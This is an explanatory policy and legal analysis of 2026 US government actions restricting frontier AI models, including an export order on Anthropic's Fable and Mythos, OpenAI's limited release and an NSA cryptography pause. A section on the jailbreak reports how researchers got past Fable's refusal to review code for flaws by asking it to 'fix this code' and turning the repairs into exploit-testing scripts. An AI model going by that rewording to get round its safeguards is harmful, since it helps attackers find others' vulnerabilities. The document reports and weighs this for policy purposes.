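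The stated worry was that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to the Reuters report in Dawn. Lutnick did not identify any such user or use, or give any evidence. Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* observed that he also did not mention cybersecurity, which the two sides had been arguing about all day.

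In its June 12 statement, Anthropic wrote that the government had given it "only" verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company had also read a report, but had to infer that the order was based on it.

The written and spoken reasons therefore hardly overlapped, and officials gave reporters several more. *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (Axios) reports one official's claim that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences. Semafor's sources mentioned a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. thezvi cites reporting in The Verge that traced the suspicion to an incident some weeks earlier. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*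 (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the controls on the company's "recklessness".

Each of these reasons implies a different condition for lifting the order. Anthropic could repair a safeguard, but it couldn't speed up the government's own security work. A company that doesn't know the real reason can't tell what would get the order lifted.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, gave the fullest version of the government's case in a post on X on June 13. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had broken through the guardrails that separate Fable from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. The administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, he refused, and the government acted "reluctantly", according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Rozenshtein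 quotes Sacks as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

Sacks's account is second-hand. He said he believed it to be true after talking with people inside and outside government, and he did not present test results. Another official told Axios that competing models did not pose the same threat because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos. That would explain why the government singled out Anthropic, but only if the jailbreak had given access to the capabilities that set Mythos apart.

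The best public description of the jailbreak comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and has held two government advisory roles. Anthropic showed her Amazon's report. The researchers gave Fable software with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security issues, but it wrote repairs when they asked it to "fix this code". *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the researchers then turned those repairs, manually and in several steps, into scripts for testing whether the repairs worked.

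An attacker could abuse this by submitting someone else's code and finding its flaws from the lines the model changes. But Moussouris argued that defenders need the same help and that any attempt to block it would weaken the model for them. About 100 cybersecurity professionals signed an open letter asking the government to rescind the controls, noting that other models, some of them Chinese, could do similar reviews.

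Anthropic later published its own tests, in which several less capable models found the same flaws as Fable. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models tested could do the same, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5. The company's first statement had left out the exploit code, a significant detail, and described only the identification of "previously known, minor vulnerabilities".

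The two sides were partly addressing different questions. Anthropic focused on what the researchers had obtained, and the published evidence suggests it was nothing special. The government's defenders could say that the output hardly matters if a trivial change of wording can get past the safeguard on the strongest hacking model. thezvi, who rejects that argument, compares it to worrying about a bear that has left its cage but so far eaten only two flowers.

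He also proposes a test that could settle the matter. Testers would use Amazon's method to try to attack, through Fable, real unpatched software in which Mythos had found a serious weakness that weaker models could not exploit. Anthropic's published comparison is less demanding because it covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. It shows that this output was ordinary, but not how far someone could push the technique.

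Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. It also says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own model-testing office, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did hold that view of the old safeguards, it is hard to reconcile with an emergency order, but Anthropic is the only published source for this.

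On the evidence so far, Anthropic has the better case about how dangerous Amazon's finding was, but it may still have been wrong to keep Fable running on Friday afternoon. Even thezvi, who considers the government's case nonsense, thinks Anthropic should have taken the model down while arguing.

### Clearance and conditions

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15, and talks continued almost daily. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Amodei took a hands-off role, which reduced friction, and that co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials.

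On June 26 Lutnick wrote to Brown that Anthropic could restore Mythos to "certain trusted partners". The partners were more than 100 American companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). An annex listed them, and the exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios's *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

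The government thus cleared the model with fewer safeguards first and kept its controls on Fable, the more restricted version. That makes sense if the concern was who would use the models, since known institutions are easier to trust than the general public. But neither Axios nor Wingrove and Metz could establish how Anthropic had satisfied the government.

The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Lutnick wrote in a letter seen by Reuters that Anthropic had agreed to three things:

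1. It would look for security risks and address them without waiting for the government to raise them.
2. It would cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models.
3. It would report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. The second condition is much broader than the original order, which concerned two existing models.

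Anthropic described its side of the arrangement in more detail. It would give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would also quickly share information about serious jailbreaks and dedicate staff and computing power to joint research. It promised to work towards a voluntary industry-wide security standard.

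The company had by then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also interrupted harmless coding and debugging more often. An order about foreign access had therefore led to a limit on what the model would do for all users, including Americans. Users could at least see this limit, because Anthropic announced it and Fable displays a notice whenever the classifier blocks a request.

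### Whether using a model counts as an export

Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented use of export law because it targeted the mere use of a model. The letter covered sending a model out of the country and releasing it to a foreign person anywhere. Applying these rules to use is legally difficult because customers who use a model do not obviously receive it in either case.

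A customer in Toronto who asks Fable a question gets text back, while the model's weights, design and source code stay on servers the customer never sees. Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this exchange as a release of the model's technology. The export bureau explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

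In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that existing controls traditionally did not cover such use. The bill is not conclusive evidence, since legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that officials already claim.

The government's best reply may be to point to distillation, in which someone asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. If a foreign user can extract much of a model's ability through its answers, giving that user access resembles a slow transfer of the technology.

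Harvard Law Review answers by comparing distillation to reverse-engineering ordinary software. Computers run object code, which people mostly can't read, unlike the source code that programmers write. The rule on deemed exports excludes object code, even though an engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. If handing over object code isn't a release, answering questions probably isn't one either, even though the answers could be used for distillation.

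The theory that a model's answers are the controlled item would avoid this problem, because the user does receive them. But Lutnick's letter controlled the models themselves and did not mention particular kinds of answers. Under this theory, a ban on all foreign access would also make sense only if Fable's safeguards could not stop the dangerous answers, so the lawyers would still have to argue about the jailbreak.

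Gizmodo reported that Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, thought the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". (An API lets other companies' software use a model.) On that reading, Anthropic could have kept serving customers everywhere and only had to keep foreign employees from accessing the model weights. But a company would have to risk criminal prosecution to test that reading. The threat of penalties was therefore enough to put the broadest reading into effect, even though no court had accepted it.

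The military-intelligence rule raises a separate problem because it concerns a limited set of countries, while Lutnick's letter applied to every foreign person. thezvi lists Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, plus two further country groups in the regulations. Under the letter, Anthropic needed a licence to let a Canadian engineer in its San Francisco office use Fable.

The rule does cover "diversion", so the government could argue that anyone abroad might pass access on to Chinese intelligence, or that Chinese agents might pose as Canadians. This argument has some merit because nationality is easy to fake online. But it would justify a worldwide ban on almost any useful online service, and an American citizen could pass on the answers just as easily. It also does little to explain a ban on employees whose identities Anthropic checked when it hired them.

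The power to impose interim controls may suit a worldwide order better because it is not tied to military intelligence. But the section of the act that grants this power also requires an interagency and public-notice process. In a letter released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four House members asked whether Commerce had followed that process. The company Legion LegalTech challenged the order in court on June 23, while Anthropic kept negotiating.

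### The testimony on interagency review

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export bureau, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that no interagency review of the letter had taken place and that none was required. Other departments would have had a formal say only if Anthropic had applied for a licence.

Representative Pramila Jayapal asked whether Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the letter. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it. According to S&P Global, Kessler said "It wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI.

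In the exchange as S&P Global reported it, Kessler did not say whether he meant a test of Amazon's technique or a more general assessment from before the launch. CAISI would have had less than a day to test the technique, between Amazon raising the alarm on Thursday evening and the letter arriving. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, so even a careful assessment there would not have given another department a chance to disagree.

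Kessler also told the committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the June executive order. Because the order's framework is voluntary, Kessler came close to saying that the government may punish companies that decline to take part.

### Who knew, who could object, and what followed

The president, the Commerce and Treasury secretaries, Amazon and at least five other companies knew about the alarm before users did. Axios did not name the five, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them compete with Anthropic. Members of Congress seem to have learned of the order from the news. The House members who wrote to Lutnick on June 18 relied on "publicly available accounts" and had to ask which legal authorities the Commerce Department was using.

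Anthropic was able to object, first by telephone and then in public, but its customers were not. Spencer Fane notes that the government imposed and lifted the controls without notifying or consulting the businesses they disrupted. Britain's prime minister asked for an exemption, but President Trump refused, Gizmodo reported. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that the administration had insisted in a June memorandum that no company should be able to switch off AI that American forces depend on. A week later, the administration made Anthropic cut off allies.

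Independent experts could contest the technical claims only because Anthropic had shared Amazon's report with one of them, Moussouris. Kahn reports that an unnamed source told Axios that the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's choice of her may have inflamed the dispute. A reviewer both sides accepted in advance would have been harder to dismiss.

Later reviewers have a signed, dated letter with legal citations, which is more than an informal request would have left. Most of what the public knows about the letter came from two sources the government did not control. The public learned the ban's scope and the kind of jailbreak behind it from Anthropic's statement. It learned the legal provisions and the military-intelligence rationale from copies of the letter that reached Reuters and Bloomberg, which made the legal criticism possible. Without these sources,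 users would have seen two models disappear on a Friday night, and perhaps a brief news report that the government was involved, since an official was already talking to Axios.

The government's contributions to the public record were Sacks's post, a few comments from officials and spokespeople, and Kessler's testimony five weeks later. The calls on June 12 are much harder to review because no transcript is public and the two sides disagree about whether Anthropic refused to fix a serious flaw or tried to explain that there wasn't one.

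The government restored access to the models, but neither Lutnick's conditions nor Anthropic's account of the settlement included compensation for customers, a finding about the original evidence, or a requirement to decide who had been right about the jailbreak. On June 12, Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. By June 30, it described "a constructive resolution" and thanked its users, as well as the researchers and industry partners who had helped bring the models back.

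## Informal requests and unpublished review rules

For several hours on June 12, before the Commerce Department's letter arrived, officials were only asking Anthropic to withdraw Fable. If the company had agreed, the government would have achieved the shutdown with far less scrutiny.

Most forms of scrutiny apply only when the government uses a legal power. Presidents have to report to Congress on emergency economic measures, for example, because the statute that authorises those measures requires it. An official who phones a company to ask a favour isn't using a statute, so no statutory reporting duty applies. Informal requests are also hard to challenge in court. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main law for challenging federal agencies, a company can usually contest only "final" agency action, which the Supreme Court defined in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) as a decision that completes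 the agency's deliberations and has legal consequences. A request formally has no legal consequences, and a judge may well conclude that the company could have refused.

Informal requests also tend to be vague. An official might ask a company to pause work in some area and leave the staff to decide what that area includes. Cautious lawyers will probably stop more work than the official intended. A reviewer a year later can't easily separate what the government wanted from what the company chose, and may find that nobody told the company it could resume.

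Officials have good reason to ask a company before ordering it to act, provided the company can realistically refuse. A request is quick, the company can bargain over it, and officials who could act only by order might issue more orders, with criminal penalties attached.

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

On June 24, twelve days after the export order against Anthropic, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government wanted the company to release its next model, GPT-5.6, first to a short list of trusted partners. Officials would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period" (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). Stan describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

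The request came out of conversations with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology. These offices advise the president and coordinate policy but do not license products.

OpenAI confirmed the arrangement two days later. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that the government had approved roughly 20 customers, which OpenAI had not named. The company complied but objected publicly, writing that such a process should not "become the long-term default". It expected to offer the model more widely within weeks.

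The public therefore knew that the request existed, who had received it and roughly what it required, but not how officials chose the customers. A security firm not on the list could not tell whether officials had turned it down, OpenAI had never put it forward, or nobody had thought of it, and it had no obvious office to complain to. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that there was no law, no process and no oversight.

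OpenAI also gave its own reasons for going slowly. It said that the model, which it called GPT-5.6 Sol, was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks and did not cross the company's own risk threshold. But it acknowledged that the model could pose unforeseen risks, especially if people combined it with other tools, and said that this uncertainty and the model's jump in ability justified a phased release.

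OpenAI might well have staged the release without being asked. Given how it described the process, it would have been much less likely to offer the government a veto over individual customers. The overlap between a company's own reasons for caution and a government request matters for accountability, because both the company and the officials who asked can say that it would have done the same thing unprompted.

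It is hard to judge how free OpenAI was to refuse. The export order had just shown what could happen to a developer that said no, and Anthropic's models were still offline when Altman wrote to his staff, so officials would hardly have needed to mention the risk.

### The framework under Executive Order 14409

The administration already had a plan to make such requests more orderly. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, gave agencies 60 days to produce a secret method of testing models and a voluntary procedure for reviewing them. The order itself is public, and its official text is in the Federal Register (*Executive Order 14409*, 2026).

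Officials use a "classified benchmarking process" to measure how good models are at cyber operations and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) assigns the decision to the NSA's director, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, and others.

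Under the voluntary framework, which is the procedure around the tests, developers can ask whether a model counts as covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing also covers preclearance, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

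On August 3 a White House official said the framework had been ready by the deadline, but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* points out that the order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. Axios treats the threshold as classified too, which is a natural reading because the order deals with the threshold and the classified process in the same sentence. However, the order also lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

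So officials were free to publish the framework, but the order does not require them to, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* notes. The White House official said that unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", which is true but does not explain the decision to withhold the framework.

Officials have good reasons to keep the tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a detailed list of dangerous hacking tasks would be useful to attackers. These reasons don't apply to the rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and the choice of trusted partners, which Axios expected the framework to contain. Publishing those rules could show customers, rivals and allied governments how officials pick partners without helping attackers.

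What outsiders know about the contents comes from people who attended or heard about a White House meeting with companies on August 4. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, collected the main points:

- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".
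- Companies should submit models that are close to ready for launch, not early versions.
- Officials from several agencies carry out the review.
- During the review the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the company's own employees may have only limited access to it.
- Open-weight models, which anyone can download, appear to fall outside the framework.

If the point about employees is right, the framework covers internal use of models as well as their release. Developers use unreleased models for their own research, so a 30-day review could interrupt that research.

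The meeting included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and Nolan reports that the companies present agreed to the arrangement. This is better than a rule that the companies it covers can't read. But smaller developers were unsure whether they could submit a model, and makers of open-weight models feared that customers would move to closed ones that looked "government-approved". People who disagree about how much regulation AI needs apparently agree that they want to see the rules. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally opposes heavy AI regulation, called the result a "de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, complained that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only tech companies know what is in it.

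VandeHei reported in December that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and that NSA scrutiny was in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime", but he named neither the models nor his sources. If he is right, officials have been exercising something close to the licensing power that the order disclaims, which would cast doubt on whether the framework is voluntary. Kessler's remark to Congress about the "tools" available against companies that ignore the order makes this more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

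The choice of the NSA also affects what the public can learn. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses that an intelligence agency makes the final decision, not a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI, the model-testing office within NIST at the Commerce Department, has published some of its findings. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office credits CAISI with showing "in a public fashion" how Chinese models compare with American ones, and with publishing research on significant security vulnerabilities. The letter also cites a June 9 Wall Street Journal story headlined "White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow".

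Outsiders can check government claims against public test reports. In the dispute over Fable, the only published account of CAISI's view of the safeguards came from Anthropic. If more testing moves to an agency that rarely publishes, such second-hand accounts will become normal.

On September 29 the administration added to the arrangement by announcing another executive order and an accord with the industry, and the vice president praised working with companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Two weeks later the August framework was still unpublished. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asked which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to allies such as Britain, which runs its own testing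 institute.

### The reported pause in cryptography research

The review framework is secret, but the public at least knows it exists. The NSA's dealings with developers over cryptography were much more secret until the first week of December, when several news organisations reported that the agency had asked laboratories to stop using AI to look for ways to break encryption.

Anthropic and OpenAI have confirmed part of the background. In a joint statement on December 5, they said that they had promptly reported the weaknesses they found to the government and had consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when" (Anthropic, 2026). They also said that they had restricted access to the findings and were strengthening safeguards on their commercial and internal models, so that the models would not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The safeguards on commercial models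 limit what customers can do with them.

The companies did not attribute the limit to the government, and their statement does not mention a pause or a request for one. But they did cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which suggests that someone had asked them to slow down.

Altman went a little further on a podcast the next day. He said the government "correctly has decided they get to make" the decision about how such work proceeds and "who sees what when". This implies that the government has claimed a say over the research, but it doesn't establish that the government asked for a halt.

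The evidence that the request was made comes from unnamed sources. VandeHei could not say whether all the laboratories had complied. A Reuters report of December 6, carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cited two people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request. They said Google's research had nearly stopped in November, and one of them said Anthropic had paused in October.

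*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises two further accounts. The New York Times reported that the NSA wanted any remaining work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. The Information reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told researchers in mid-November to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions could break cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". An executive might give an instruction like Chen's after a government request, or unprompted, out of worry.

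The NSA responded on December 8, telling Lotz (2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*) that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", but was helping the laboratories defend themselves against foreign intelligence services. *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) noted that the agency did not say whether it had asked firms to pause or narrow their cryptography research. Reuters sought further comment and got no immediate reply, according to *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (The Straits Times, 2026).

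An agency could truthfully issue that statement after asking three companies to stop one line of work, if it believed the pause protected technology in general. Several newsrooms reported a request within a few days, although their sources may overlap, and the NSA did not deny it outright when it had an easy chance to. The agency therefore probably asked for something, but it is much less clear what it asked for, when, and whether each company stopped because of the request.

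Reuters' sources also described rules that the NSA was considering and had already shared with companies. People in the industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work. The NSA would see significant code-breaking results first, and companies would limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements, how the government would impose them or which agency would enforce them. The Commerce Department, not the NSA, has historically been responsible for controlling the spread of American cryptography.

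Some kind of pause is defensible, because organisations need time to replace vulnerable encryption. Even OpenAI and Anthropic do not expect to finish moving their own systems off it until the first half of 2027. VandeHei, who described the secret regime, also called the government's approach "smart, proactive thinking".

Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, thinks the effort will fail because foreign companies will do the research that Americans can't. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind. Another warned that the government might classify some foreign cryptographers' work in a way that barred them from seeing it.

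The case for the pause depends largely on how close other laboratories are to the same discoveries, and officials may know more about that than Soghoian does. But the pause also hurts defenders. While American researchers aren't looking for weaknesses, banks and standards bodies don't learn which algorithms to replace first. The banks and standards bodies couldn't tell the NSA this because they didn't know the agency was making the decision.

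### The cryptographers' dispute of 1977 to 1981

The NSA has tried to restrain cryptographers before, with both requests and orders. In the mid-1970s academics began to publish serious work on cryptography, which until then had been done largely by governments. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee writing as a private citizen, warned the IEEE, an engineering society, that authors and speakers might be breaking arms-export rules. The NSA said he had acted on his own. Martin Hellman, a Stanford cryptographer, went ahead with a conference at Cornell that October, where he presented two students' papers himself on a university lawyer's advice so that the students would not bear the legal risk.

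In April 1978, the government issued a secrecy order on George Davida's encryption device, and he faced prison if he discussed it. The chancellor of his university, Wisconsin–Milwaukee, protested, the press reported the story, and the government withdrew the order within about two months. Carl Nicolai, an inventor in Seattle, received a secrecy order on a voice scrambler that same spring, and the government lifted it later in the year.

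Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, then tried persuasion, arguing in public that some publications could damage national security and asking academics to discuss what to do. In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, convened the Public Cryptography Study Group. Mathematical, computing and engineering societies sent representatives, including Hellman and Davida, and the NSA's general counsel also took part.

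In February 1981 the group proposed a trial of voluntary review. The NSA would invite authors to send it cryptography papers before publication. It would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes, deletions or delays it wanted. If an author disagreed, either side could take the matter to a committee of five. The NSA's director would appoint two members, and the president's science adviser would choose the other three from a list drawn up by the president of the National Academy of Sciences. The committee could only make recommendations, and the author could publish regardless.

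Davida dissented. He argued that the NSA had not shown that open research did enough harm to justify restraint, and that restraint would weaken the protection of everybody else's data.

The trial went ahead, but it never became much of a barrier to publication. Some authors sent papers to the NSA, which sometimes asked for changes, and others ignored the scheme. Researchers at MIT sent the agency copies at the same time as they circulated papers to colleagues, so it had little chance to ask that the work be kept secret. Participation declined as the field grew and more of the work took place abroad.

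A later case shows that such requests can work on a large government contractor. In 1989 Xerox submitted a paper by one of its researchers, Ralph Merkle, to the NSA before publication, and agreed when the agency asked it not to publish. The paper came out anyway because a reviewer passed a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and civil-liberties campaigner, who posted it online.

Today's frontier developers are much more like Xerox than like the academics of 1981. A mathematics professor lost very little by turning down the NSA and needed to publish to build a career. A frontier developer may have government contracts, depends on officials for export permission, and can keep a result secret for months without anyone outside noticing. The 1981 scheme also had to persuade hundreds of scattered researchers, any of whom could ignore it. In 2026 officials could apparently stop much of the leading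 work by talking to three companies.

The academics also negotiated in the open. Anyone could read the group's proposal and Davida's dissent, and the scheme let a disappointed author take a dispute to a committee on which the NSA's appointees were a minority. Nothing comparable is known to exist for the 2026 pause. The comparison suggests that the agency could state its requests publicly and give people a way to disagree without publishing any cryptographic secrets. The NSA may still be right about the danger this time, since AI may find weaknesses far faster than the academics of 1981 did.

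### When a request becomes coercion

American law limits what officials can achieve by asking, mainly through the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The leading case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent a book distributor lists of publications it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission couldn't ban anything, but it thanked him in advance for his cooperation, reminded him that it could recommend prosecutions and told him that the police had the lists. A police officer then visited to ask what he had done about the listed publications, and the distributor stopped selling them.

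The Supreme Court treated this as unconstitutional censorship, saying that people do not "lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats". The plaintiffs were four publishers, although the notices had gone to the distributor. So someone harmed by a request to another company can sue, at least with good evidence. The publishers had such evidence because the commission's notices were in writing.

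The Supreme Court reaffirmed the principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's top financial regulator, had met executives of the insurer Lloyd's and offered to go easy on unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices ruled unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise and try to persuade, but they may not say something that a reasonable person would understand, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech.

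Courts have looked at an official's tone, the official's power over the recipient, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. The Supreme Court found these factors useful guides but treated none as decisive.

On the public evidence, OpenAI's case would be weak under this test. The two White House offices do not regulate OpenAI, and the company described the limits as temporary. A lawyer arguing that OpenAI was threatened would point to the export order, which another part of the same administration had just imposed on a competitor. A judge could consider that, but an unspoken threat is difficult to prove. A case over the cryptography pause would be weak for similar reasons, since the NSA has no obvious power to punish a developer and Altman has endorsed the government's role.

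A company's denial that it was threatened does not always decide the case. In *Backpage v. Dart* (2015), a sheriff near Chicago pressed Visa and Mastercard to stop serving a website that carried sex advertisements. Visa said it had not felt threatened. The appeals court still ruled for the website, reasoning that a company was unlikely to admit giving in to a threat.

*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) makes it much harder for outsiders to challenge informal government pressure in court. Two states and five social media users sued, alleging that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. Although they had obtained many emails between officials and the platforms, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that they lacked standing to seek an injunction, meaning that they had not shown the personal stake a court requires. They had to link a particular official's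 pressure to a particular platform's action against them and show that it was likely to happen again. The link was hard to show because the platforms had their own reasons for moderating posts and had begun doing so before much of the pressure.

A customer would face the same difficulty with OpenAI's stated reasons for a phased release, and with the safeguards on code-breaking that Anthropic and OpenAI announced, which responsible companies might adopt without prompting. The Court in *Murthy* also rejected a broad "right to listen", so a cryptographer who merely hoped to read the laboratories' results would need a closer connection to the researchers.

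Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, warned that if officials carry out a coercive campaign "with enough sophistication, it may get by". The majority would answer that judges shouldn't supervise every conversation between officials and companies, many of which are useful. That answer is reasonable for social media, where the plaintiffs at least had emails to use as evidence. It is less reassuring when the conversations are secret, because the people with a motive to sue can't get the evidence, and the companies that have it may prefer to stay on good terms with the government.

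These cases also protect only speech. Publishing a new attack on an encryption method is speech by almost any definition, and a request to suppress it fits the precedents fairly well. Courts have not settled whether a company is speaking when it gives customers access to a model. *Vullo* may help a little, because selling insurance isn't speech either, but the alleged aim there was to punish a group for its advocacy. Officials who limit a model because they fear cyberattacks can say they have no interest in anyone's opinions.

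Even a plaintiff who proves coercion may not get much. In 2025 an appeals court threw out the NRA's claim for damages against Vullo because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. Federal officials have stronger protection, because the Supreme Court held in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) that people cannot sue them for damages directly under the Constitution for retaliating against speech. That mostly leaves injunctions, for which the plaintiff must show that officials are likely to apply the pressure again. This might be the easiest part of the case for a frontier developer that releases a new model every few months, since officials could apply pressure at each release.

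## Review by judges

The June order against Anthropic's models did not need a judge's approval, and no judge ever ruled on it. None of the American powers that could halt a model requires a judge's approval beforehand, so a court reviews an order only if the company, or someone else harmed by the order, sues.

The evidence a judge sees depends on how the case begins. When officials need approval first, as they do for a British technical capability notice, the judge reads the government's application, usually with nobody there to dispute it. When the company sues, the judge also hears from people who know the model, although those people may not have seen the government's evidence. A customer who sues may have only an error message and some news reports as evidence.

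### The exemption for export controls

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a judge can normally set aside an agency's decision because the evidence doesn't support it or because the agency skipped a required step. Congress removed most of that protection for export controls. Section 4821 of Title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act, exempts the government's work under that act from the Administrative Procedure Act's sections on court review, public notice and hearings. A company therefore can't get an is-informed letter cancelled just because the evidence behind it is thin, which is the complaint Anthropic would most naturally have made in June.

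A company that disobeys the letter gets a little more review. The Commerce Department must hold a formal hearing before it imposes a civil penalty, and in a criminal trial the company could argue that the letter did not cover its conduct.

Despite the exemption, courts can hear claims that an order violates the Constitution or that officials went beyond the powers Congress gave them. In *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), a federal appeals court said this about a similar exemption in an earlier export law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs online persuaded another appeals court that the First Amendment protects source code.

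An AI developer may do better with a claim about due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a Chinese-owned company challenged a presidential order to sell its wind farms near a Navy training site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the government should have given the company notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply. Officials could still withhold the classified evidence.

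Showing that officials exceeded their powers is much harder. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company argued that the Commerce Department could not put it on an export blacklist over human rights. The D.C. Circuit required the company to show that the department had violated a clear and mandatory command in the statute, and the company failed to win an injunction. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared such claims to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate last throw in American football.

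The argument that using a model is not an export would therefore be weaker in court than it first appears. A judge might think that the Commerce Department had misread its rules and still find that the department had not broken any clear command. The complaint that the department skipped an interagency process might be stronger, if the statute makes that process mandatory for interim controls. If officials had used Treasury sanctions instead, the exemption would not have applied, and Anthropic could have asked for ordinary review of the evidence.

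### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, is the only company known to have challenged the June controls in court. The small San Jose business makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, built on Anthropic's models. It sued in federal court in Washington on June 23, asking a judge to cancel the order and saying it would seek an injunction in the meantime. Legion described the harm in its complaint as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

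Legion was unusually well placed to show standing, the personal stake in a case that the plaintiffs in *Murthy* failed to establish. Some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada, so the order covered them directly. Legion also claimed a contractual right to use Fable, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It could connect its loss to a government decision without guesswork because Anthropic had publicly said why it switched the models off.

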